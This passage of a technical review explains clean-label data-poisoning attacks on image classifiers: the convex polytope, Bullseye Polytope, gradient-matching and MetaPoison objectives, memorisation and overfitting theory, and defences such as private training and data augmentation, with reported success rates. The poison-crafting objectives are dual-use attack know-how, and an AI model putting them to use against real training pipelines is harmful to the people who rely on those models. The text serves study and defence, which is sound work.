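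Suppose the attacker starts with five photographs of ships, each with a lead of 3 points on the ship side. If the five poisons carry equal weight, the attacker must change each photograph's lead by 6 points on average, to 3 on the frog side, to match the target. An evader who could edit the target would need to change only that photograph's lead, by just over 3 points. By this rough comparison, putting the target inside the hull takes more images and a bigger change to each than evasion does, even when the poisoner knows the feature extractor perfectly.

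### When the guarantee does not apply

Proposition 1 covers only classifiers that put every poison in the poison class, and the victim's training may not produce one. In the two-dimensional example, the poison at (−2, 0) lies deep among the frogs. Suppose there are clean frogs at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The poison is in their convex hull, so by the same proposition any linear classifier that gets both frogs right will also classify the poison as a frog. The victim must therefore misclassify at least one of the three points. Vertical boundaries through (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) both misclassify only the distant poison, but the first classifies the target as a frog and the second classifies it as a ship. The proposition doesn't determine which of these boundaries training will produce.

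Likewise, if the target lies in the convex hull of clean frog images that the victim classifies correctly, no arrangement of poisons can make the victim misclassify it.

A linear layer with more features than training examples can usually fit every example, and Zhu and colleagues chose training settings meant to make the victim overfit its 500 images. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) used the same settings and found that, with five poisons, the trained victims classified 84% of the poisons as ships. When an attack failed, the victim's training data usually contained clean frogs close to the target, and the victim often classified a few of the poisons as frogs too. Using ten poisons instead of three raised the attack success rate from 28% to 58%. The larger set was more likely to outnumber the clean frogs near the target, though it generally did not surround the target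 any better.

A poison that the victim fits easily may also be useless. When Aghakhani and colleagues capped the change to each pixel value at 0.01 of the brightness range, the victims classified 96% of the poisons as ships, but the attack succeeded in only 4.5% of trials because the poisons had hardly moved from their original positions. At a cap of 0.03, the victims classified only 82% of the poisons as ships, but the attack succeeded in 33% of trials.

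The guarantee also requires the target to lie in the hull in the victim's own feature space. An attacker who knows $\phi$ can check this, but one who doesn't has to build the poisons on substitute models, and two networks trained on the same images can place those images differently in feature space. The hull of five points has at most four dimensions, while a feature space has hundreds or thousands, so even a small difference between the networks will almost certainly move the target out of the hull.

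The target can still be assigned to the poisons' class if it lies slightly outside their convex hull. With two classes, and counting distances on the wrong side of the boundary as negative, a hull point's distance to the boundary is the weighted average of the poisons' distances. The target therefore joins the poisons' class if its distance to the closest hull point is less than that point's distance to the boundary. The attacker can try to make the gap between the target and the hull small in many networks at once, hoping it will also be small in the victim's network.

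### The convex polytope attack

Zhu and colleagues turned this aim into an attack. Suppose the attacker has $m$ substitute models and $k$ poisons. Write $t_i$ for the target's features in network $i$, and $p_{ij}$ for the features of poison $x_p^{(j)}$ in the same network. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\{c_{ij}\},\,\{x_p^{(j)}\}}\; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\lVert t_i - \sum_{j} c_{ij}\, p_{ij} \big\rVert^2}{\lVert t_i \rVert^2}$$

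subject to the weights $c_{ij}$ being non-negative and adding up to one in each network, and to no pixel value of a poison differing from its base image by more than $\epsilon$. Each term is the squared gap between the target and a weighted average of the poisons in one network. The division by $\lVert t_i \rVert^2$ stops networks with large feature values from dominating the sum. The attacker first finds the best weights for the current poisons, then takes one gradient step on the poisons, trims any change beyond the cap, and repeats this up to 4,000 times.

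The weights used to average the poisons can differ between networks, so the target may lie near one poison in one network and halfway between two others in the next. Zhu and colleagues compared the polytope attack with a version of feature collision that brings every poison close to the target in every network. With five poisons and 18 networks, a perfect collision requires 90 feature vectors to match the target's, whereas the polytope attack requires only 18 weighted averages to match. The hull of any set of poisons is also never farther from the target than the nearest poison, because the hull contains every poison.

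Looser requirements also made the poisons harder to spot. In one example, the attacker altered photographs of hooks so that a model would classify a fish as a hook. The feature-collision poisons showed a fish tail, and in one case almost a whole fish, while the polytope poisons had no obvious pattern.

Zhu and colleagues ran their main test with frozen features on the frog-to-ship task described earlier, using five poisons among 500 images and 50 target frogs. They limited the change to each pixel value to 0.1 of the brightness range, or about 25 of the 255 steps. The attacker had 18 substitute models, three from each of six architectures. There were eight victims. Six shared the substitutes' architectures but started from different random weights, and two had architectures the attacker had not used. The substitutes and victims had learned from the same 48,000 images. Feature collision succeeded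 on at most half of the 50 frogs for every victim. The convex polytope attack succeeded on close to half or more for most victims, and Aghakhani and colleagues put its average advantage at 20%.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) objected that this comparison was unfair because the polytope attack had a hard cap on pixel changes while feature collision had only a penalty, as in the original objective. Zhu and colleagues, however, say they used the cap of 0.1 in all their experiments. Schwarzschild and colleagues also re-created the polytope experiment with a ResNet-18 victim that the attacker knew fully, and the attack succeeded in 88% of trials. The rate fell to 19% when they added data augmentation, the random flips and crops standard in training image networks.

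### Centring the target

The convex polytope objective reaches its minimum once the target is inside the poisons' convex hull, even if it is barely inside. Suppose the poisons are at (−0.1, 0) and (3.9, 0). The target at (0, 0) is between them, with weights of 0.975 and 0.025, so the loss is zero. But if the victim's feature extractor placed the target 0.2 further to the left, it would be outside the hull. With poisons at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), the target would have to shift by more than 2 to end up outside.

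Aghakhani and colleagues found that the polytope attack tends to leave the target near the edge of the hull like this. They measured how evenly the weights were spread over the five poisons by their entropy, which is 2.32 for equal weights. The attack's weights averaged about 1.70, roughly what three equally weighted poisons would give. Their own attack, Bullseye Polytope, fixes every weight at $1/k$ and so minimises the distance from the target to the centre of the poisons. If $\bar p_i$ is the mean of the poisons' features in network $i$, the attacker solves

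$$\min_{\{x_p^{(j)}\}}\; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\lVert t_i - \bar p_i \rVert^2}{\lVert t_i \rVert^2}$$

under the same cap on pixel changes.

Zhu and colleagues had remarked that their objective turns into feature collision if all the weights equal $1/k$. This is a mistake, as Aghakhani and colleagues point out in an appendix. Equal weights give the Bullseye objective. For one network, leaving out the scaling and the index $i$, the two are related by

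$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j} \lVert p_j - t \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar p - t \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j} \lVert p_j - \bar p \rVert^2$$

The left side is the feature collision loss per poison, and the first term on the right is the Bullseye loss. The last term measures how spread out the poisons are. Of the two methods, only feature collision penalises that spread, so the left side equals the Bullseye loss only when all the poisons have the same features or there is just one poison. The table applies the three losses to the examples with the target at (0, 0).

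| Poisons | Feature collision: mean squared distance to the target | Bullseye: squared distance from the centre | Convex polytope: squared distance from the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, −0.5) | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (−2, 0) and (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.1, 0) and (3.9, 0) | 7.61 | 3.61 | 0 |

Feature collision favours the first pair, which a victim can separate from the target. The polytope loss is zero for both other pairs, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Only the Bullseye loss favours the pair with the target in the middle.

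Equal weights also help if the victim fails to fit a poison. If the target is exactly at the centre of the poisons, its lead as a ship is the average of their leads. Suppose four poisons have a lead of 1 as ships and the victim misclassifies the fifth, with a lead of −2. The average is 0.4, so the target is still classified as a ship. If the misclassified poison had a weight of 0.6, the target's lead would be −0.8 and the attack would fail.

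Bullseye Polytope raised the success rate over the convex polytope attack by an average of 7.44 percentage points on Zhu and colleagues' frozen-feature task, and by 26.75 points when the victim retrained the whole network. Both figures come from a version that averages each poison's features over three random variations of every substitute model. To test whether centring was responsible for the gain, Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine sets of fixed, unequal weights. More even weights generally worked better, especially on architectures the attacker had not used, so fixing the weights does not by itself explain the gain.

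They also tried every pairing of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets for each pair and eight victims. The average success rate was 41%. The frog-to-ship pair had the most successes of the 90 pairs, with 35 out of 40, but its rate over the full set of 50 frogs was only 47%. When the poison class was "airplane", the attack succeeded in 16% of trials. The 2019 results all come from the frog-to-ship pair, so they may somewhat overstate the attacker's success.

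### Results when the attacker knows the features

Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark that limits every attack to changing pixel values by at most 8 of 255 steps. *SAGE* and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* later ran attacks from this benchmark. The table gives success rates for attackers who knew the victim's frozen feature extractor.

| Experiment | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
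|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 25 poisons among 2,500 images | 22% | 33% | 85% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues, TinyImageNet, 250 poisons | 49% | 14% | 100% |
| *SAGE*, CIFAR-10, 500 poisons, caps of 8 to 22 steps | 15–35% | – | 95–100% |
| *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, CIFAR-10, hard targets | 1.2% | – | 49.8% |
| The same paper, easy targets | 28.4% | – | 94.7% |

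Bullseye Polytope did best in every row. The convex polytope attack beat feature collision on CIFAR-10 but did much worse than it on TinyImageNet, which has larger images and more classes, so a looser objective doesn't guarantee a better attack. Feature collision never came near the perfect success rate of 2018. In the *SAGE* experiments, the linear layer had about 5,000 weights and was trained on 50,000 images, so the victim was no longer guaranteed to fit every poison. Bullseye Polytope still succeeded almost every time, which fits the averaging argument, since the target can change class even if the victim misclassifies some of the poisons.

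These results depend heavily on the attacker knowing the extractor. Aghakhani and colleagues took the benchmark's CIFAR-10 poisons, which the attacker had built on a single ResNet-18, and tested them on another with different weights. Success rates fell from 85% to 10% for Bullseye Polytope, from 33% to 7% for the convex polytope attack, and from 22% to 6% for feature collision. The 2019 experiment showed that an attacker with many substitutes does better, but those substitutes had learned from the same images as the victim's extractor. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained the substitutes on entirely different CIFAR-10 images, both polytope attacks succeeded in only 20–25% of trials, and centring the target barely helped.

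## Do overfitting and good generalisation help or hinder a poisoning attack?

"Generalisation" has two meanings in poisoning research. It can mean the victim's ability to classify new inputs correctly, which hurts the attacker because the target frog is a new input. It can also mean how well the poisons transfer from the substitutes to the victim, which helps the attacker. Zhu and colleagues use both meanings. They write that the polytope attack tolerates more "generalization error" than feature collision, meaning a larger mismatch between networks, and that good generalisation may help a victim classify the target correctly despite the poisons.

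Overfitting also has mixed effects. A victim model that fits its training data closely will fit the poisons, but its prediction for the target frog may not change.

### The rational victim

Zhu and colleagues assume that a "rational victim" will usually overfit its training set. Test accuracy often keeps improving after the training loss has levelled off, so a victim who wants the most accurate model keeps training until the model fits almost every example, including the poisons. A model that has learned to label the poisons as ships will probably give the same label to a target close to them. Zhu and colleagues chose the victims' training settings in their experiments to match this assumption.

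Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason why accurate models fit odd examples. His measure of how far a training algorithm memorises example $i$ of a training set $S$ is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid h \text{ trained on } S] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid h \text{ trained on } S \text{ without } i]$$

If a network labels a strange-looking ship correctly in 95% of the training runs that include it and in 15% of those that don't, the memorisation score is 0.8.

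Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, many of them rare, such as ships photographed from directly above. Suppose a training set of $n$ examples contains just one from some subpopulation. Memorising its label will improve accuracy on future examples if the subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all data, but not if the example is an outlier. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner has to memorise both kinds to get the benefit. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible subpopulations, in which the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and a learner that doesn't fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

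A clean-label poison exploits this because it resembles a rare kind of ship with frog-like features. A victim model that does not fit such images will also do worse on genuine rare ships. But if an odd example belongs to a subpopulation with many other examples, the model can learn the right label from those, and memorising the odd one can do harm. The same applies to a poison whose features lie among those of many clean frogs. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

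Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data and comparing those trained with a given image to those trained without it. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, they found 888 test images, out of 10,000, for which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. For 774 of these, only one training image had so large an effect. A single training image can therefore change how a network classifies an unseen one, which is what a poisoner with a small budget needs.

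Each memorised image affected very few others, however. When Feldman and Zhang removed all the influential training images, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%. This drop accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points that the network lost on the whole test set. The influential images also tended to look like the test images they affected, and the pairs with the strongest influence were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. A clean-label poisoner has to get a similar effect from a picture of a ship that doesn't look like the frog.

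### Fitting a poison without moving the target

Suppose a clean model gives every image in some region a lead of 3 points as a frog, and a poison labelled "ship" lies in that region at $p$. A flexible model can fit the poison by adding a bump to the ship score, so that the lead of "ship" over "frog" becomes

$$h(x) = -3 + 4\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - p \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

At the poison the lead is 1, so the model labels it a ship. The model labels a target at distance $d$ a ship only if the exponential exceeds 3/4, which means $d < 0.76\sigma$. If the target is 1 unit away, the attack succeeds with a bump of width $\sigma = 2$ and fails with $\sigma = 1$. The loss on the poison is the same in both cases, so fitting the poison doesn't determine how the model labels the target. The width of the bump depends on the learning rule and on any clean frogs nearby, because a wide bump would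 make the model misclassify those frogs too.

A linear layer on frozen features cannot change its scores only near the poison, because it has to shift or turn a flat boundary. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) contrasts linear rules with flexible ones and shows that flexible rules also differ from each other. Its experiment scattered 400 training points over a square and gave 80 of them, chosen at random, a minority label. All three rules compared fit their training points exactly. The nearest-neighbour rule assigned 21% of the square to the minority label, AdaBoost (a weighted vote of decision trees) 13%, and a random forest, which averages many trees, only 6%. A target at a random place in the square would be less than a third as likely to get the minority label from the forest as from the nearest-neighbour rule.

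Statisticians call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts new data about as well as possible. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) proves that this can happen in two-layer neural networks even if an adversary corrupts a constant fraction of the labels, provided the classes are well separated. But the guarantee covers the error averaged over all inputs, so it doesn't protect a particular input, whose misclassification would hardly change the average.

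Fitting noise seems to do more harm than this in practical deep networks. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, trained a large image network to tell the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles after flipping some labels at random. More flipped labels led to more test errors, and extra training data did not eliminate the damage, a pattern they call "tempered" overfitting. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) found that, in a simple setting, overfitting becomes more benign as the input dimension grows.

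Smoothness explains part of the damage. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label cannot return to the right value immediately, so it is also wrong near that point. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) proved that for regression, where the model predicts a number, overfitting in a fixed number of dimensions can be benign only if the fitted function has very steep slopes. Very wide networks with the standard ReLU activation function lack these slopes, but adding tiny, rapid fluctuations to the activation function produces them. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) extended the negative result to a broader class of functions that fit noisy data and are close to the smoothest possible fit.

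These theorems are of limited use to a poisoner, because they assume that a fixed share of the data is noisy. In the proof by Haas and colleagues, each noisy point spoils a volume proportional to $1/n$, so the total volume that five poisons spoil would shrink as the victim adds clean data. The radius of each spoiled region shrinks slowly in high dimensions, though: in ten dimensions, ten times as much data reduces it by only about 21%. The noise in these proofs is also random, whereas an attacker chooses where to put the poisons. A clean-label poison is not really mislabelled either, although its features can make it act like a mislabelled frog.

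Small pockets of error are more useful to an evader than to a poisoner, because an evader can move the frog into a nearby pocket, while a poisoner needs the pocket to include the frog where it already is. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved that, given enough data, any classifier that fits random wrong labels will have an error within a small distance of at least a quarter of all inputs. This can be true even if its test accuracy is high. The theorem needs an impossible number of images (about $10^{784}$, by their estimate) to apply to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but experiments show the effect with the 50,000 that researchers use.

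### When the victim trains the whole network

In end-to-end training, a network can also fit a poison by moving the poison's features. In the earlier example, poisons at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) surround a target at (0, 0), so a linear classifier on frozen features cannot fit both poisons without also classifying the target as a ship. If training moves the first poison to (1, 0), a vertical boundary through (0.5, 0) puts both poisons on the ship side and leaves the target on the frog side.

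Zhu and colleagues expected something like this. All the poisons are pictures of ships, so a whole network can probably learn to tell them from the frog. They built poisons on 12 substitute models from four architectures, then retrained all of each victim's layers on the 500 images. Poisons designed for the last layer's features almost always failed. They never worked on ResNet50, even though that architecture was among the substitutes. They succeeded most often on ResNet18, which was not among the substitutes but is smaller and should generalise less well.

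An experiment by Feldman and Zhang supports this explanation. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its features, and then trained new linear layers on random subsets. Only 38 training images reached their threshold for memorisation, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network each time. The frozen extractor had already learned from every image and its label, and had placed atypical images close to others of their class. A victim trained end to end can likewise move a poison towards the clean ships. In an ordinary transfer-learning attack, the extractor has never trained on the poisons, so the linear layer has to fit them where the extractor places them.

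Zhu and colleagues improved the attack by applying the polytope objective at several depths of each substitute network at once. A linear classifier does worse on features from earlier layers, so the frog is less firmly grouped with other frogs there. Using several depths also works much like adding shallower networks to the substitutes. The attack then succeeded in more than 60% of trials on every victim that shared an architecture with the substitutes. GoogLeNet remained very difficult to attack. Its architecture was not among the substitutes and differs more from theirs.

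*Witches' Brew* tested a harder case, in which the victim starts from random weights and learns all its features from the poisoned data. It compared older objectives with its own method, gradient matching. This method designs poisons so that training on them changes the weights of all layers in roughly the same direction as training on a mislabelled copy of the target would.

| Objective | Six-layer network, pixel cap of 32 steps | ResNet-18, pixel cap of 16 steps |
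|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |

The two networks had different caps, so depth may not explain the whole drop in the first two rows. Gradient matching was no less effective on the deeper network, even with the tighter cap. A network with more capacity can resist poisons that rely on fixed features and still be vulnerable to poisons designed for the way it learns.

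### Capacity and unfamiliar training data

With frozen features, more capable victims can be easier to poison. Zhu and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on knowing the victim's training images by training the substitutes and one group of victims on separate sets of 2,400 CIFAR-10 images per class. Poisons still transferred to some victims, including ones with architectures the attacker had not used. They worked better on the higher-capacity networks DPN92 and DenseNet121 than on SENet18 and MobileNetV2. Overlap with the attacker's architectures doesn't explain the difference, since each pair contains one architecture used in the substitutes and one that wasn't.

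Zhu and colleagues suggest that high-capacity models overfit more to their training sets. They also conclude that the attack can remain powerful without the victim's data "as long as the victim's model has good generalization". These explanations are compatible. If the victim and the substitutes have both learned features that work well on new images, they are more likely to place the frog and the poisons in similar relative positions. A linear layer that fits the poisons will then often misclassify the frog too. The experiment does not separate these effects, and the four networks differ in more than capacity.

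If the victim trains every layer, extra capacity gives the model more ways to fit the poisons separately from the target. In the related case of random label noise, *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports that widening a ResNet on CIFAR-10 reduced the harm from fitting wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues' finding that small networks were the most susceptible when trained end to end is consistent with this. Neither result establishes a general rule, since gradient matching works well against ResNet-18.

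### Limiting the pull of single examples

A victim can also change its training so that no single example has much influence. Differentially private training does this to protect people whose records are in the data. At each step, the victim computes a gradient $g_i$ for every example in a batch of $B$, shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, and adds random noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

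With learning rate $\eta$, one poison can move the weights by at most $\eta C / B$ per step. Poisons tend to have large gradients, so this limit restricts them more than it restricts clean examples. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) followed one attack on a model trained on Purchase-100, a set of shopping records. The poison's gradient averaged 7.46 times the length of a clean one under ordinary training and 1.14 times under private training.

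They then tested attacks with a single clean-label poison. On Purchase-100, a tight limit alone cut the success rate against a linear model from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same limit cut the rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost 48% of its accuracy. A setting with added noise gave about the same protection, with a 15% loss of accuracy.

Attackers largely overcame the limit by using several poisons, because the poisons' effects add up. On Purchase-100 they still succeeded at least about 95% of the time, although the average number of poisons they needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43 as Hong and colleagues tightened the limit. Heavy noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but it also cut the linear model's accuracy by three-quarters.

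Feldman would predict some loss of accuracy, since private training prevents a model from memorising useful rare examples along with the poisons. He cites earlier work in which private training cut accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. His theory also implies that accuracy drops most for rare subgroups.

Strong data augmentation can defend against poisoning with less loss of accuracy. Mixup blends two or more training images and their labels in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another, and cutout blacks out a patch. MaxUp makes several altered versions of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested these methods against gradient matching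 on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and uses it while designing the poisons.

| Training method | Success of basic attack | Success of adaptive attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flips and crops | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Private training, low noise | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| Private training, higher noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |
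| Mixup of two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

Despite the paper's title, there is a trade-off between protection and accuracy. Two-image mixup, CutMix and cutout lower accuracy by only about half a percentage point, but the two augmentations that reduced the basic attack's success rate to 5% lower accuracy by 4.6 and 6 points. The success rates are averages over 20 runs with random targets, so small differences mean little. As *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* points out, such averages also hide how much difficulty varies between targets.

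Borgnia and colleagues think that gradient matching "gerrymanders" the decision boundary to form a pocket around one target, and that mixup removes such pockets by making predictions change gradually between training images. But mixup also weakens the poison's perturbation by blending images together, and these tests cannot separate the two effects.

Augmentation protects less well against poisons that surround the target. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) reports further tests in which mixup and CutMix each cut the success rate of feature collision from 80% to 5%. The success rate of the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target, fell from 95% only to 70% with mixup and 50% with CutMix. Against gradient matching on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, two-image mixup lowered the success rate from 90% to 50%, and four-image mixup lowered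 it to 30%.

An attacker who knows what kind of data augmentation the victim uses can recover much of the success rate lost to it, without knowing the exact random transformations. In *Witches' Brew*, gradient matching succeeded every time against victims that did not augment their data. When victims used random flips and crops, the success rate fell to 32.5%, but it rose to 91.25% once the attacker also applied random flips and crops while designing the poisons.

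Early stopping, which ends training before the model fits every example, violates the rational-victim assumption. Mallinar and colleagues trained the same small network on noisy MNIST labels either for one pass through the data or until it fit every label. Overfitting was benign after one pass and tempered once the network fit every label. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* also found that stopping early avoided most of the harm from wrong labels. Both tests used random label noise, so they do not show how much early stopping would weaken poisons designed for one target.

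Victims can also remove suspicious examples before or during training. In a test reported in *SAGE*, the attack succeeded in 30% of trials without a defence, and the model's accuracy was 61.5%. Deep k-NN, a filter for images whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours in feature space, reduced the success rate to 20% but accuracy to 55.8%. Another defence, EPIC, left the success rate at 30% and reduced accuracy to 55.7%. SAGE's own method, which compares training images with a set of verified clean ones, reduced the success rate to 10% with no loss of accuracy. The other two defences may have reduced accuracy by discarding unusual but genuine images, which an accurate model needs to memorise according to Feldman's theory.

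## How do attackers predict the effect of retraining, and what does it cost?

Feature collision and the polytope attacks avoid the bilevel problem by treating the feature extractor as fixed. If the victim trains the whole network, the attacker has to estimate how the trained weights would change with the poisons. Researchers call the gradient that includes this effect a hypergradient or metagradient. Attackers can compute this gradient exactly for simple models. For deep networks they long relied on approximations, and a very crude one has worked surprisingly well.

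### Implicit differentiation

Let $J(\delta, \theta)$ be the victim's average training loss on the poisoned data, and let $A(\theta) = L(f(x_t;\theta), y_p)$ be the attacker's loss, which is low when the model classifies the frog photograph as a ship. Suppose that training ends at a minimum of $J$. The slope there is zero in every direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\delta, \theta^*(\delta)) = 0$$

This is still true after the attacker changes $\delta$ and the victim retrains. The derivative of the left side with respect to $\delta$ must therefore be zero too, which by the chain rule gives

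$$M + H\,\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \delta} = 0, \qquad M = \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial \theta\, \partial \delta}, \qquad H = \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial \theta^2}$$

Solving for $\partial\theta^*/\partial\delta$, the factor that an evader does not need, gives the poisoner's gradient:

$$\frac{dA}{d\delta} = -M^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta A(\theta^*)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta A$ describes which changes in the weights would make the model more likely to classify the frog as a ship. The matrix $M$ describes how editing a poison's pixels changes its contribution to the training gradient. The Hessian $H$ measures the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse converts a change in the gradient into a shift in the weights that minimize the loss. A gradient change of 0.001 moves the minimum by 0.001 in a direction with curvature 1, but by 1 in a direction with curvature 0.001.

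The formula is exact for a victim that averages its data. The mean of $n$ points minimises the average of $\tfrac12(\theta - x_i)^2$, so $H = 1$ and each point has $M = -1/n$. Moving one of 100 points by one unit therefore moves the mean by 0.01, as in the earlier example with class means.

Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, use the same reasoning to estimate what happens if one training example counts for slightly more or less. Raising the weight of example $i$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ changes the attacker's loss by about $\varepsilon$ times

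$$-\nabla_\theta A^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L_i$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that example. An attacker can edit the example to make this number as negative as possible. Koh and Liang's attack of 2017, which feature collision later outdid on the dog-and-fish task, worked this way. The conditions suited it, because the victim trained only a linear layer. With a small penalty on large weights, the loss of such a layer has a single minimum and positive curvature in every direction. Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines and Demontis and colleagues' attack on logistic regression also solved the bilevel problem directly.

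Even against linear models, an attacker may not need this calculation. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Vascon and colleagues (2021) compared bilevel attacks with a simple rule. To damage a classifier of frogs and ships, the rule places points labelled "ship" where frog images are most densely packed. The attacker builds each point by blending a few existing images and never retrains the victim model. On pairs of handwritten digits and pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the rule lowered accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks did, and sometimes more, with much less computation. But the attack was indiscriminate and used false labels, so the result doesn't show that a clean-label attacker could change the prediction for one target with so little computation.

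Deep networks violate the assumptions behind the formula. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) explains that implicit differentiation is accurate for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction, but isn't guaranteed to be accurate for others. Many settings of a deep network's weights fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions. The curvature there is zero, so $H$ has no inverse. Size is also a problem. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has more than 100 trillion entries, and attackers can only approximate the effect of its inverse, which usually makes the result less accurate.

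Even with an exact inverse, the formula would predict only how one minimum shifts after a very small change in the data, not which minimum the victim's model reaches from its own random starting weights.

### Differentiating through training

An alternative is to treat training as one long calculation and differentiate through it. If the victim uses gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, each step is $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\delta, \theta_k)$. Let $S_k = \partial\theta_k / \partial\delta$ be the response of the weights after $k$ steps. Differentiating the update gives

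$$S_{k+1} = (I - \alpha H_k)\, S_k - \alpha M_k$$

The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, and the last term is the direct effect of the edited poisons on the current step. The attacker no longer has to assume that training reaches a minimum or that the Hessian is invertible.

If the curvature stays constant, the two approaches agree more closely as the number of steps grows. In a direction with curvature $h$, the response after $K$ steps of size $\alpha$ is a fraction $1 - (1 - \alpha h)^K$ of the response that implicit differentiation predicts. Two steps give 75% of it if $\alpha h$ is 0.5, but 2% if $\alpha h$ is 0.01. A calculation with few steps therefore recovers most of the response in directions of high curvature and little of it where curvature is low.

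Simulating many training steps can make the computed response to an edit grow out of control. If the loss curves downwards along some direction, so that $\alpha h$ is −0.1, for example, every step multiplies the earlier response by 1.1. After 100 steps the multiplier is almost 14,000. The response also grows in size at each step if the curvature is so high that $\alpha h$ exceeds 2. Deep networks can meet both conditions during training. The computed gradient may then be huge, even though it still describes only the effect of an infinitesimally small edit.

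Memory is a more immediate obstacle. Backpropagation works from the end of a calculation to its start, so backpropagating through a training run requires the weights from every step. Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 125 takes 80,000 steps. Each copy of ResNet-18's weights is about 45 megabytes, so storing them all would take about 3.6 terabytes.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to avoid this storage with back-gradient optimisation. The attacker trains a model and then runs the updates in reverse, reconstructing each earlier set of weights from the next and accumulating the gradient. This requires training to be reversible, but Engstrom and colleagues point out that even basic stochastic gradient descent isn't exactly reversible, and rounding errors build up during the reverse pass.

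*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) reports that Muñoz-González and colleagues differentiated through 60 to 200 training steps for deep networks, and that their attack compromised simple models but not deep ones. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that neural networks might be more resilient to poisoning than other learning algorithms. Later attacks suggest that the attack's failure on deep networks was largely due to the method. The approach is still used for simpler models. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes an attack on regression models that reinitialises the weights before each update to the poisons, trains for a set number of steps and differentiates through all of them.

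### MetaPoison: two steps ahead, from many starting points

Huang and colleagues shortened the calculation to two training steps. In their MetaPoison attack, the attacker takes a partly trained substitute with weights $\theta_0$, simulates two steps on the poisoned data and adjusts the poisons to lower the target's loss at the end:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\nabla_\theta J(\delta,\theta_0), \quad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha\nabla_\theta J(\delta,\theta_1), \quad \delta \leftarrow \delta - \beta\,\nabla_\delta A(\theta_2)$$

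$\beta$ is the step size for the poisons. After each update the attacker trims the poisons back to the permitted size.

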